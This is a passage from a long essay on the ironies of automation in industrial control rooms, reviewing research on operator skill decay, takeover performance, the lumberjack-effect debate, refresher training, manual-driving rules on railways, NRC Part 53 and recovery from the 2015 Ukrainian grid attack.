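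Written procedures can't fully replace this knowledge. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, extend the point to work in general. They argue that systems keep running because people adjust what they do to make up for gaps in the design, and that training people to follow procedures exactly removes some of their ability to adjust.

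In 1983, automated plants were largely run by people who had once controlled them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants depended on skills that later generations of operators could not be expected to have. Most of the operators with manual experience have presumably retired.

Even an operator who has forgotten nothing can lack awareness of the plant's present state. People who control a process by hand keep conclusions and predictions about it in their heads, for example that a tank will need refilling by three o'clock, and these take time to build up. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A burst main at the invented water works allows only ten minutes, so an operator who has not been following the network will have to act on whatever the screen shows at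 that moment.

These losses develop at different speeds, so one test can't detect all of them. Skill and knowledge fade over months or years, and a simulator session can detect the decline. Awareness of the plant's current state can disappear within an hour, but a session that starts with a briefing misses this loss because the briefing restores awareness before the test begins. A crew could therefore pass every annual drill and still not know what the plant had been doing when its controller failed.

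### Watching and checking

An operator who follows the plant closely all shift would keep more of this awareness, but people can't do that for long when little happens. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's vigilance experiments, published in 1950, which showed that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a display that barely changes. She concluded that automatic alarms with a sound signal have to monitor for rare faults. But operators may not notice when the alarms themselves fail, as happened at FirstEnergy's controls in Ohio in 2003.

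Managers sometimes try to hold operators' attention by having them log readings. Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Manzey and colleagues later saw something similar in participants who opened the right readings but could not report them.

Even an alert operator cannot verify the decisions of a computer that follows fully specified rules in real time, because the computer can decide faster than a person and weigh more variables at once. Bainbridge called checking such decisions "an impossible task". She thought operators could judge only whether a decision seemed acceptable, but if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should settle a disagreement.

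Operators can check some automated functions more easily than others. An operator watching the pump scheduler can easily see whether the tank is within its limits, but can't tell whether the scheduler has chosen the cheapest pump speeds. For chlorine dosing, the operator can check against a laboratory sample. Checking is impossible only when the operator has neither a separate measurement nor a simple limit to compare the result with.

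Operators may understand what they are losing. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching it to manual. She thought a skill is valuable partly because it gives operators confidence that they could take over if necessary. Without that confidence, the job is boring but carries great responsibility, and offers no chance to acquire the abilities the responsibility requires.

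### How reliability removes practice

The automation paradox follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a controller fails in a way that requires a takeover once every five years, and five crews share the shifts equally. Each failure gives practice to only one crew, so a given crew meets one every 5 × 5 = 25 years on average. If failures happen at random, the chance that a crew has handled at least one in the past ten years is

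1 − e^(−10/I)

where I is the crew's average interval in years.

| Failures that need a takeover | Average interval for one crew | Chance that a crew has handled one in the past ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One a month | 5 months | Almost certain |
| One a year | 5 years | 86% |
| One in 5 years | 25 years | 33% |
| One in 20 years | 100 years | 10% |

Even these figures overstate how much practice operators get, because failures differ. If there are five equally common kinds of failure, the crew in the third row meets each kind once in 125 years on average. Perhaps only one crew member worked the controls during the last failure, and that person may have left since. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators learn little from the work.

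A more reliable controller can be safer even if its operators get worse at taking over. If a controller fails once a year and its practised operators mishandle one takeover in ten, the plant has 0.1 mishandled takeovers a year. If an upgrade cuts failures to one every five years, but the operators get out of practice and mishandle three takeovers in ten, the rate falls to 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 a year. The upgrade would make matters worse only if operators mishandled more than half of all takeovers.

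The error is more likely to be in the safety analysis. If engineers update the controller's failure rate but keep the old figure for how often operators mishandle a takeover, they will predict 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 mishandled takeovers a year, a third of the true number. The failures that remain after an upgrade may also be harder to handle, since engineers tend to fix the faults they understand. Engineers should therefore remeasure how well operators take over after each upgrade.

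### Which skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on people who learned a task and then stopped practising. Performance had barely declined immediately after training, but after more than a year without practice it had fallen by an average of 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then do worse than about 92% of people who had just finished training. Performance declined less on physical tasks than on mental ones, and less on tasks that depended on speed than on those that depended on accuracy.

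This is probably a fair warning for a plant operator who learned to take over on a course and has never done it since. An operator with ten years of manual control may lose less, because well-practised skills last longer and operators use related skills on every shift. The finding about mental tasks matters most for a control room, where the hard part of a takeover is usually working out what has gone wrong.

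In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly routine and non-routine flights in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even though many said they seldom practised these skills. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next on the route, and recognising an instrument failure. The crew of Air France 447 faced such a failure in 2009.

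The pilots who did worse at these mental tasks also tended to let their minds wander from the flight more while the automation was on. This suggests, though it can't prove, that following what the automation is doing helps preserve knowledge as well as awareness.

Bainbridge started with hands-on skill, such as moving a valve by the right amount, but these results suggest putting more emphasis on the ability to diagnose, which seems to fade sooner. A plant whose takeover drills test only whether operators can work the valves may therefore be checking the skill they are most likely to retain. However, the pilots had learned to fly before they relied so heavily on automation, so the study is weak evidence about people who have never done the job by hand. The researchers also had no measurements of the same pilots' skills from years earlier, so they had to infer the decline.

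The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. It compares colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 procedures. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the tool was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

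A loss of that size in three months would be alarming, especially as the doctors were still doing colonoscopies throughout. But the study was observational, and other things also changed. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more rushed. In the second period, even the procedures that used AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than the doctors had found unaided in the first. Randomised trials have generally found that such tools raise detection, so the workload or the mix of patients probably explains part of the fall.

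The doctors may also have changed their habits without losing any skill. Someone used to seeing a box around each polyp might search less carefully when the box is missing. The nearest parallel in a plant is an operator who is used to software that highlights abnormal readings and then has to find one on an ordinary screen. The study is some reason to test operators on this task within months of introducing the software. It is weak evidence about their ability to take control of a process, because the endoscopists did not have to do that.

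Bainbridge's worry about the next generation is harder to study, because its members have no earlier skill to lose, but researchers can watch people learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers do tasks with an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. Programming for an hour or so is very different from running a distillation column, but the experiment was randomised, and its result fits Bainbridge's claim that people learn how a system behaves by working on it themselves. A plant could guard against weaker learning by having trainees run a function by hand before they use its automation.

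### Awareness while the automation works

Awareness is easier to study in experiments than skill decay, because the effect should appear within a session. An early experiment compared people who controlled a system by hand with people who watched an automatic controller do it. Strauch (2017) recounts in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* that Wickens and Kessel found the people in control were better at detecting failures. A person who moves a control and sees an unexpected response has a clue that a passive observer lacks.

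*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) compared five arrangements for making decisions in a simulated navigation task. Depending on the arrangement, participants decided alone, received recommendations from an expert system, approved its decisions, could veto them, or had no say in them. These correspond closely to manual control and the four levels of automation from advisory to fully autonomous. The expert system then failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

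After the automation failed, participants who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than those who had been making the decisions themselves. They had noticed much the same facts but understood less about what those facts meant. These effects were smaller for participants at intermediate levels of automation. Endsley and Kiris attributed the difference to the shift from actively working out an answer to passively receiving it.

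This helps explain why a good display may not be enough for a takeover. An operator could read every pressure correctly and still not have combined them into an explanation. But the task was short and the participants had no professional expertise in it. Reactor operators have spent years learning what patterns of readings mean, so they might need much less time to catch up.

Automation can also improve awareness by giving people time to think. Bainbridge cited a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots using an autopilot reported planning in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The autopilot probably freed them then to think about the problem.

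Research on cars has found a similar split. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier studies, found that automation can improve drivers' awareness if they are motivated or told to watch the surroundings, but that awareness falls below that of manual drivers if they turn to other tasks. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe the evidence on partly automated driving as mixed, with some studies finding an unsuitable mental workload and others a workload much like that of manual driving.

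The effect on a control room therefore depends on what operators do with the time that automation frees. If managers give a crew a second plant to supervise because the first now runs itself, the crew will probably know less about the first.

### The lumberjack effect

In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different amounts of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at any stage or took over a later stage, such as choosing an action as well as diagnosing the fault. To be included, an experiment had to measure how well people did the automated task, and either how well they performed after an unexpected failure or how aware they were beforehand.

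For each experiment, they calculated the correlation between the amount of automation and each result. A correlation of +1 means the result rose with every increase in automation, −1 means it fell with every increase, and 0 means there was no consistent relationship.

| Result | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | −0.34 |
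| Awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | −0.24 |

With more automation, people did better at routine work but coped worse when the automation failed. Wickens had called this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". The workload result fell just short of statistical significance.

The harm seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. If that is right, a plant takes on more risk when its software starts to recommend responses than when it starts to diagnose faults. Both count as advisory operation on the scale of machine authority, so this is another reason to rate the stages separately.

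The correlations measure how consistently the results moved together, not how much they changed, so an average of −0.34 does not mean that operators perform 34% worse. The figure for failures comes from only nine of the experiments, about half of which found no relationship.

A more serious limitation, which Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, is that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. One of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. The others tested air traffic controllers, airline pilots, and military personnel on a task that doesn't yet exist. More automation helped routine performance in one of the four experiments, hurt it in another and made no clear difference in two. None showed the predicted loss of awareness or worse performance after a failure.

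That is weaker evidence against the trade-off than it sounds. The meta-analysis recorded a correlation of 0 when differences were not statistically significant, and small experiments often miss real differences. The experiment with military personnel working outside their expertise had six participants, and the one with the futuristic task had three for each amount of automation. In the experiment with airline pilots, Sarter and Schroeder's study of icing, wrong advice harmed performance. A plant operator would surely call wrong advice a failure, but the meta-analysis did not count this harm as performance after a failure because the aid had not stopped working.

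### Reactor crews in a simulator

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment on whether the trade-off applies to professionals in a realistic control room. Licensed crews carried out procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant. The software that guided them through the procedures had four settings, from manual to highly automated. During the scenarios, a pressure relief valve failed to close, much as one had at Three Mile Island.

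Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 conference slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, give fuller results for this 2002 experiment.

| Measure | Change with more automation | Does it fit the lumberjack effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | None found | No |
| Performance in handling the fault | None found | No |
| Awareness | Rose | No, the opposite |
| Workload | None found | No |
| Operators' ratings of cooperation with the automation | Got worse | Yes |
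| Operators' ratings of difficulty from being out of the loop | Got worse | Yes |

The slides also describe an experiment on the French power company EDF's simulator. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient, with no sign that they harmed participants' awareness or response to faults. This is closer to a full test because it measured both sides of the trade-off. But most participants were engineers, not licensed operators, and each worked alone.

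In a third experiment, from 2009, the automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the crew helped when equipment failed. An expert pressed a button whenever the crew seemed to have lost track of what was happening. The researchers combined the button presses with performance data, video and interviews, and narrowed the records to 17 probable cases. Experts examined these cases, and Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred. The automation had far more authority here than in the procedure experiments, but the study was exploratory and also varied the displays and staffing.

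Their last example undermines the idea of ranking such work by level at all. They tried to check the automation levels that experts had assigned to six scenarios in 1998. To do this, they counted the active controllers, interlocks and other devices, and measured how long each operated. Depending on how they counted, almost any ranking was possible. This supports assigning levels to single functions instead.

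### Was it a proper test?

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a 2020 reply by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, raises five objections to the experiment with licensed crews. The most important is that the automation never failed. A valve in the plant stuck open, but the software guiding the crew kept working. More automation could well help people manage a broken valve, but that would be little evidence of what happens when the software gives a wrong instruction or shuts down.

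This objection seems right for anyone concerned with takeover. But plants have many more broken valves than procedure software failures, and operators need to handle both. Jamieson and Skraaning's result is useful evidence that automated procedures need not make a crew worse at noticing and fixing plant faults, but it can't show that the crew could carry on without the procedures.

Wickens and colleagues also doubted that the experiment had measured awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, but a person can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. The operators at Three Mile Island would probably have scored well on such a question about the relief valve, even though they did not realize it was stuck open. The reported rise in awareness is therefore weak evidence about the kind of awareness operators need to take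 over.

The operators' own ratings deserve more weight than Jamieson and Skraaning gave them. With more automation, the crews felt less involved and less able to cooperate with the system, which Wickens and colleagues see as support for their prediction. The crews' unfamiliarity with the software could also explain these ratings, and people are not always good judges of their own performance. But experienced operators may notice a problem before it shows up in a test with a few scenarios.

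The remaining objections concern the experiment's design. It did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and in failures, and its eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They had reanalysed the data with two more scenarios from the same series and again found no effect on response time or performance, with a statistical power of 0.94. That makes a large effect on these measures unlikely. But the added data were of the same kind, so they can't answer the objection that the software never failed.

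### What survives

The lumberjack effect is unproven as a general law for professional plant crews. Johnson (2025), writing about the design of industrial systems, still presents the trade-off as clear and cites the 2014 meta-analysis. That claim gives designers a reason to test a crew with the automation switched off, but they should not use it to predict how badly the crew will do. The conclusion that skilled crews are immune has even less support.

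This dispute largely leaves out skill decay. Nearly all the experiments lasted hours or days and compared amounts of automation among people who had just been trained or were still in practice. Even a perfect result from a reactor crew in 2002 would not show how that crew would perform after ten years of using automated procedures. The evidence on long-term decay is indirect and comes from Arthur and colleagues and Casner and colleagues. Both studies suggest that the main concern for plants should be the loss of diagnostic skill.

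Experiments with students show that people can lose awareness of a process within a single session, and driving research suggests that this happens mainly when they turn to something else. Simulator crews know that something will go wrong, so they have good reason to pay attention. Operators on an ordinary night shift have much less reason, so even realistic simulators may underestimate how much awareness operators lose.

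None of these studies gave professional crews years of reliable automation and then took it away. Such an experiment would have to be large. If practised crews mishandle 10% of takeovers and unpractised ones 30%, researchers would need about 62 crews in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, with each crew judged pass or fail on a single takeover. The experiment with licensed crews had eight in total. It needed fewer because each crew worked at every setting and received detailed scores, but nobody can put one crew through both ten years of practice and ten years without it.

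## Keeping operators in practice

Nobody has run that experiment, so plants must plan their operators' practice on weaker evidence. The four main options are running a function by hand on a schedule, simulator sessions, refresher tests, and automation that returns some work to operators when little is happening. These preserve different skills. An operator who runs the pumps by hand every month keeps a feel for how the tank behaves, but may be no better at recognising a drifting analyser.

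### Running the plant by hand

Bainbridge first suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. This helps them keep their manual skills and learn what the process is doing that day.

Practising manual control usually loses little of the benefit of automation. If five crews at the ENEOS butadiene column each worked the column's two valves by hand for two hours a month, that would take up ten of about 730 hours. The plant would lose about 1.4% of the steam the AI saves, provided the operators are as good as they were before the AI was installed.

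A better objection is that practice adds risk. Suppose hand control upsets a process once in 2,000 hours and five crews each practise for an hour a week. Their 260 hours of practice would cause 0.13 upsets a year. In the earlier example of a controller that fails once every five years, practice prevents 0.04 mishandled takeovers a year. Practice is therefore worthwhile only if an upset during practice does less than about a third of the harm of a mishandled takeover. That is likely for pump scheduling, where the automation can resume control at once and the float switch still works. Operators should practise on a simulator for functions where a slip would hurt somebody.

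Software can also determine when to hand work back to operators. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, volunteers in a flight simulation supervised an automated monitoring task. Those who did the task manually for ten minutes mid-session caught more of the automation's failures afterwards. This is evidence about attention within a session, but only weak evidence about skill over years. The software may also hand work back at a bad moment, because a controller compensating for a developing fault can make the plant look stable. Handing work back at a fixed time that the crew knows in advance seems safer.

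### Manual driving on automatic railways

An undated notice from the RMT union, *Retention of manual handling / operation skills on Automatic lines*, announces an agreement that train operators on all of London Underground's automatic lines would regularly drive by hand. Before the agreement, only the Central line had such an arrangement. The union argued that operators need the skill when a train or the signalling fails.

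In Washington, train operators drive by hand in conditions such as bad weather. An error message can also prompt them to take over, according to WTOP's *How do Metro trains transition from manual to automatic modes?* (2024). Operators seem to follow the rules. In August 2025, all five trains that WMSC checked during 39 minutes of single tracking had switched to manual. So had all four trains in WMSC's *Green Line Advanced Mobile Flagging Inspection* (2025), which covered trains passing a work crew. But these rules exist to protect people on the line and provide practice only by accident. An operator could go weeks without driving by hand and then have to start on wet rails. Scheduling some manual driving in dry, quiet hours would prepare operators better.

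European railways are still deciding what to require. Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, expect drivers of semi-automatic trains to lose speed control skills and route knowledge through lack of use. They cite a Dutch simulator study that raised the possibility of limiting automatic driving to set periods, but more research is needed on which parts of a journey this should apply to. They also note that drivers trained for automatic operation may forget how to use it if few trains can run automatically.

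There appears to be no published comparison of accident rates with and without scheduled manual driving. Two London incidents suggest that such practice would leave important gaps in any case.

In September 2018 a Jubilee line train ran between two stations with ten doorways open, reaching 62 km/h. Nobody was hurt. *Train travelling with doors open on the Jubilee line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), reports that some doors had failed to open at Finchley Road. The train operator opened his cab door to look, and about two seconds later used a switch that bypassed the door interlock. He had been trained on door faults that January. RAIB thought the sudden jump in workload, tiredness or low blood sugar had probably influenced him, and that inadequate training for such jumps was a possible underlying factor. More manual driving would not have taught him to diagnose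 door faults. RAIB (2019) also wanted London Underground to assess how well operators respond to faults, which is closer to the skill he needed.

The second incident concerned attention. In December 2023 a passenger fell onto the track at Stratford station, and an automatic train struck and killed him. No one noticed the impact, and two more trains passed over him, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Brian Mitchell Prevention of Future Deaths Report* (2026). RAIB recommended a review of how having too little to do affects operators of automatic trains. TfL (2026), which runs the Underground, stressed in its reply to the coroner that investigators had found automatic operation to be only a possible underlying factor. According to the law firm Leigh Day, the coroner also complained of a lack of data on whether the training for automatic operation had improved safety. A railway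 that introduces manual driving should therefore record how operators perform before and after, so that it has data on whether the change improves safety.

### Three refreshers compared

The most direct evidence about refreshers in process control comes from Annette Kluge's group at Ruhr University Bochum. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (2018), Frank and Kluge taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated waste-water plant, in three studies of 80 each. The basic procedure had 13 steps, such as opening a valve once a tank held 200 litres, and the students had three or four minutes to complete it. In the first study, the sequence was fixed. In the second, the final steps depended on a temperature. In the third, students also had to watch a tank and carry out a second short sequence when its level passed a limit.

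All the students trained for two hours in the first week. A week later, three of the four groups in each study had a refresher of about half an hour. The students took the final test one or two weeks after that (the paper gives both intervals) and had to start the plant without help. The table shows how many of the possible mistakes they made.

| Refresher | What students did | Fixed sequence | Branching sequence | Two sequences at once |
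|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Four start-ups, with the manual | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| Skill test | One start-up, without the manual | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Symbolic rehearsal | Written exercises, such as putting steps in order | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | Nothing | 53% | 67% | 64% |

In their best attempts in the first week, the groups had averaged between 11% and 27%, so even those who practised had mostly got worse. Across the three studies, students with any refresher made fewer mistakes than those without one, and practice reduced mistakes more than the skill test did. The skill test and rehearsal did not clearly differ in their effect. In the branching task taken alone, the refreshers as a whole did not clearly reduce mistakes, though practice again did better than the skill test.

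The results look worse when measured by plant output. With two sequences at once, average output fell from 490 litres to 44 in the group without a refresher, and from 435 to 294 in the practice group. In the branching task, the rehearsal group produced less than one litre on average. These students may have remembered many of the steps, but they couldn't start the plant in time.

Frank and Kluge suggest that the skill test might be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time. Their experiment only weakly supports this. All three sessions took about half an hour, and students practised in groups of four but took the test one at a time, so the test needed more of the trainer's time per person. The practice group also started the plant four times and the test group only once, so the comparison isn't purely between practising and testing. A plant with half an hour for a refresher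 should probably use it for repeated practice, though it still needs tests to find out who has forgotten what.

The students were novices and the gaps lasted only weeks, so the percentages don't apply to experienced operators. In a summary of research on emergency skills, Ruhr University Bochum (2022) reports that even minor refreshers help and that experienced, motivated people retain more.

Evidence from working plants is scarcer. *What should I do now?* describes two field studies in the chemical industry, which has no standard for refresher training comparable to those in aviation and shipping. In the first, 24 trainee technicians practised emergencies in virtual reality, and made fewer errors and responded faster. In the second, 45 people played a training game over three sessions at work and then showed more of the teamwork it taught. The results are encouraging, but the groups were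 small and the trainers had chosen the emergencies.

### Faults nobody has practised

Engineers can't simulate a fault they haven't thought of. Bainbridge added that they may not know how the plant would behave in a fault they can predict but have never seen. In that case, operators who train on the simulator learn the engineers' guess about the plant's behavior.

Suppose the invented water works drills its crews every year on a drifting chlorine analyser, and they learn to compare it with the second one. One night, air gets into the pipe that supplies water to both analysers, and both give the same wrong reading. The crew compares them, as the drill taught, and is falsely reassured by the match. A crew that had never done the drill might send for a laboratory sample sooner.

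In *Adaptive transfer in work settings*, Frank and Kluge (2017) use the term adaptive transfer for solving a new problem with skills one already has. Repeating a procedure mainly trains people to carry it out again. They can mishandle even a familiar fault if it arrives in an unfamiliar way. In 2013, Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies from their regular training, which had given them a lot of practice in responding to these emergencies but little in recognising them. The pilots responded well when each emergency came as it did in training. When it came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely.

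Bainbridge proposed training operators in general strategies, using rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. At the water works, a crew could practise bringing the plant to a safe state before they know the cause of a fault, finding a reading that doesn't share a sensor or pipe with the suspect one, and naming an observation that would prove their diagnosis wrong. The trainer should keep adding new faults, because operators who see the same six every year will memorise them.

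Such training need not always be expensive. Bainbridge thought a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, and pictures of the control panel could teach operators to recognise faults visible in a steady state. Faults that appear as changes over time have to be taught on a simulator that shows those changes, and only training fast, accurate reactions requires one that closely copies the plant.

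| Method | Skill it mainly preserves | Main cost | Risk it adds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled manual operation | Control by hand and a feel for the process | Some efficiency | Upsets on the real plant | Plausible, but hardly measured |
| Simulator sessions | Diagnosis, teamwork and response to rare faults | Simulator, trainers and time off shift | Habits that don't fit the real plant | Good over weeks for known procedures, weak for new faults |
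| Refresher tests | Recall of procedures | An assessor's time for each person | Crews prepare only for the test | Better than nothing, worse than repeated practice |
| Work handed back in quiet periods | Attention and awareness | Software and its testing | Control changes hands at a bad moment | Short experiments |

### Mistakes on purpose

Bye suggests a more radical way to keep operators active, which he calls "a wild idea". A language model would give them good and bad advice in random order, so that they had to think about each piece. This would make use of the model's tendency to invent things.

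Increasing the number of events is a common suggestion for keeping people alert, but Bainbridge thought in 1983 that making the computer fail more often would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. An aid that is wrong on purpose could easily have the same effect.

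A control computer that fails on purpose disturbs the plant, whereas bad advice does nothing until somebody accepts it. The experiment by Manzey and colleagues also gives Bye's proposal some support, because people who had already seen their aid fail were much less likely to approve a wrong diagnosis later. Airport security already uses a similar method. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then reveals that the weapon was not real as soon as the screener responds.

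Screening software can do this because it records which weapons it inserted. Nobody knows in advance which of a language model's answers will be made up, so the plant couldn't block the bad advice or tell the operator afterwards that it was a test. This seems to rule out the random version, so engineers would have to write the wrong proposals themselves and block them.

Planted errors can also hide real ones. Suppose the dosing software makes 1,000 proposals a year, of which ten are wrong, and engineers plant 40 more wrong ones. Four in five wrong proposals are then tests, and operators may dismiss a real one as another test. Identifying each planted error as soon as operators respond to it solves most of this problem, because any error not identified as a test is real. The system should also stop planting errors as soon as an alarm sounds. A plant with a simulator can avoid these problems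 by running the tests there, and should probably start with that.

### What Part 53 requires

At plants that rely on their operators for safety, the NRC's new licensing rules, as published in the eCFR, require continuing training in cycles of no more than 24 months. Each operator must also take a complete examination at least every 24 months. An operator who fails or doesn't finish it must stop licensed duties until they have completed any remedial training and passed a retake. The examination covers a sample of the topics, and the NRC approves the programme and may send an observer.

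The plant must also have a proficiency programme, under which operators "actively perform the functions" of their job often enough to stay proficient and familiar with the state of the plant. The programme must say how operators regain proficiency if they lose it, for instance after a long illness. Plants that don't rely on human action for safety propose their own interval between examinations for the NRC to approve.

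Part 53 sets no minimum number of hours on shift. Under the older rules in Part 55, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter, and anyone who falls short must spend at least 40 hours on shift under supervision before returning. A fixed minimum is easier to inspect, but a shift spent watching an automated plant counts the same as one spent starting it up. Part 53 allows a plant to require the right kind of practice, but also to require very little, so a reviewer should find out which functions operators will carry out and how often.

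An examination at the end of a training cycle can show that operators are competent that week, but not how much they had forgotten since the previous cycle. To measure that, the plant has to test some of them without warning before training begins. If they do badly, the gap between sessions is too long, however well they do on the final examination.

### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. They opened breakers at about 30 substations and cut power to about 225,000 customers, while operators at one company watched the cursor move across their own screen. The attackers also wiped computers and corrupted the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the operators could not close the breakers again from the control room.

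Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Power was back within about one to six hours, although the companies worked with reduced automation for months. Without the crews, customers would have had to wait until engineers replaced or bypassed the damaged devices. When attackers struck a transmission substation near Kyiv a year later, staff again switched to manual control and restored power in just over an hour.

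The crews had the advantage of working local controls on the breakers, enough people for the number of substations, and staff who knew how to do the job. The high-voltage grid had also stayed live in 2015, so they had a supply to reconnect to. After the Iberian blackout, operators had to rebuild the grid itself, which is much harder.

It is unclear whether a more automated grid could recover as quickly. Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in 2016 that many US grid control systems lack the manual backup that the Ukrainians used. The speed of recovery also depends on the number of crews and substations. If each visit takes an hour, including the drive, ten crews can deal with 30 substations in three hours, but 300 would take them 30 hours. A company that has cut its field staff because it can switch everything remotely may have too few people to restore power quickly by hand, even if it has the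 breakers and instructions to do so.

The reliability standard for American transmission operators requires yearly restoration training for control-room staff and, for field crews with unusual restoration tasks, at least two hours of training every two years. The two hours may be enough to remind somebody who switches equipment by hand every week, but they seem very unlikely to keep anyone else in practice. A utility can test this by switching off remote control of one substation on a quiet day, with the supply secured by another route, and timing a crew as it operates the equipment by hand.

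### A practice plan for one crew

The plan below is for one two-person crew at the invented water works. All its hours and pass marks are illustrative.

| Exercise | How often | Hours a year | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the pumps by hand on the live plant | One hour a month | 12 | Tank stays between 3 m and 4.5 m |
| Unannounced simulator test, before any refresher | One hour, twice a year | 2 | Correct dose restored within 15 minutes |
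| Review 20 dosing proposals on the simulator, three of them wrong | One hour a quarter | 4 | At least 11 of the year's 12 wrong proposals rejected |
| Answer 12 burst-main countdowns on the simulator, four of them false | Two hours a quarter | 8 | Over the year, at least 8 of 16 false closures cancelled and no more than 1 of 32 real ones |
| Diagnose a fault the crew has never seen | Two hours, twice a year | 4 | Safe state reached in time, and a reading named that would disprove the diagnosis |
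| Restore disinfection after the chlorine valve closes | Two hours, once a year | 2 | Done within 90 minutes |
| Work the main valves on site with remote control off | Four hours, once a year | 4 | Every valve on the list moved and returned |
| Rehearse a restart after contamination, with a checker from outside the shift | Four hours, once a year | 4 | No valve opened before clean results are on file |

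The programme takes each operator 40 hours a year. The 12 hours on the pumps fall within normal shifts, so the works has to find cover for the other 28. For five crews of two, that is 280 hours of cover a year, or about a sixth of one full-time job. The programme is light compared with that of US reactor crews, who typically spend about one week in five or six in training.

The pass marks for the countdowns come from what the works assumed when it set that function's level of automation, which was that operators would cancel half of the false closures and wrongly cancel only one real closure in fifty. One crew's 32 real closures a year are too few to check the one-in-fifty rate. If all five crews wrongly cancel none of the year's 160, the rule of three puts the rate below about 2%, roughly what the works assumed.

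The same caution applies to the dosing proposals. A crew that catches only 80% of wrong proposals has about a 27% chance of catching at least 11 of 12. Five such crews would have only about a 3% chance of catching at least 54 of 60 between them. The works should therefore use each crew's score to decide who needs more practice, and the combined score to decide whether dosing can stay at its present level of automation.

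The results of the unannounced test determine whether the plan needs changing. If most crews fail it but do well after a refresher, the works should hold sessions more often before making them longer.

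## Designing and testing the handover to a person

Practice makes a crew faster, but even a well-practised crew can run out of time if the alarm sounds late or the screen doesn't show the cause. A plant therefore has to design the handover as well as train for it, add up how long the handover takes, and test that total time.

### Four stages of a takeover

The chemical industry's method divides an operator's task into detection, decision and response. For a takeover, it helps to split the decision stage into understanding what has happened and choosing what to do, because different things delay each.

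| Stage | What the operator does | What lengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Realises that the automation has stopped or is wrong | A controller that compensates for the fault, an alarm that depends on the failed part, many other alarms |
| Understanding | Works out what has failed and what the plant is doing | Not having followed the process, a message that gives no cause, several faults at once |
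| Deciding | Chooses an action | No procedure, an expensive shutdown, doubt about who is in charge |
| Acting | Carries out the action and checks its effect | A long walk, controls that need the failed system, overcorrection by someone out of practice |

Understanding the situation is often the longest stage. The manual operators Bainbridge described took 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for the process, which a planned takeover can allow for but a forced one can't. Designers can help by choosing a first action that needs little information, or by having the automation hold the plant steady while the operator works out what is happening.

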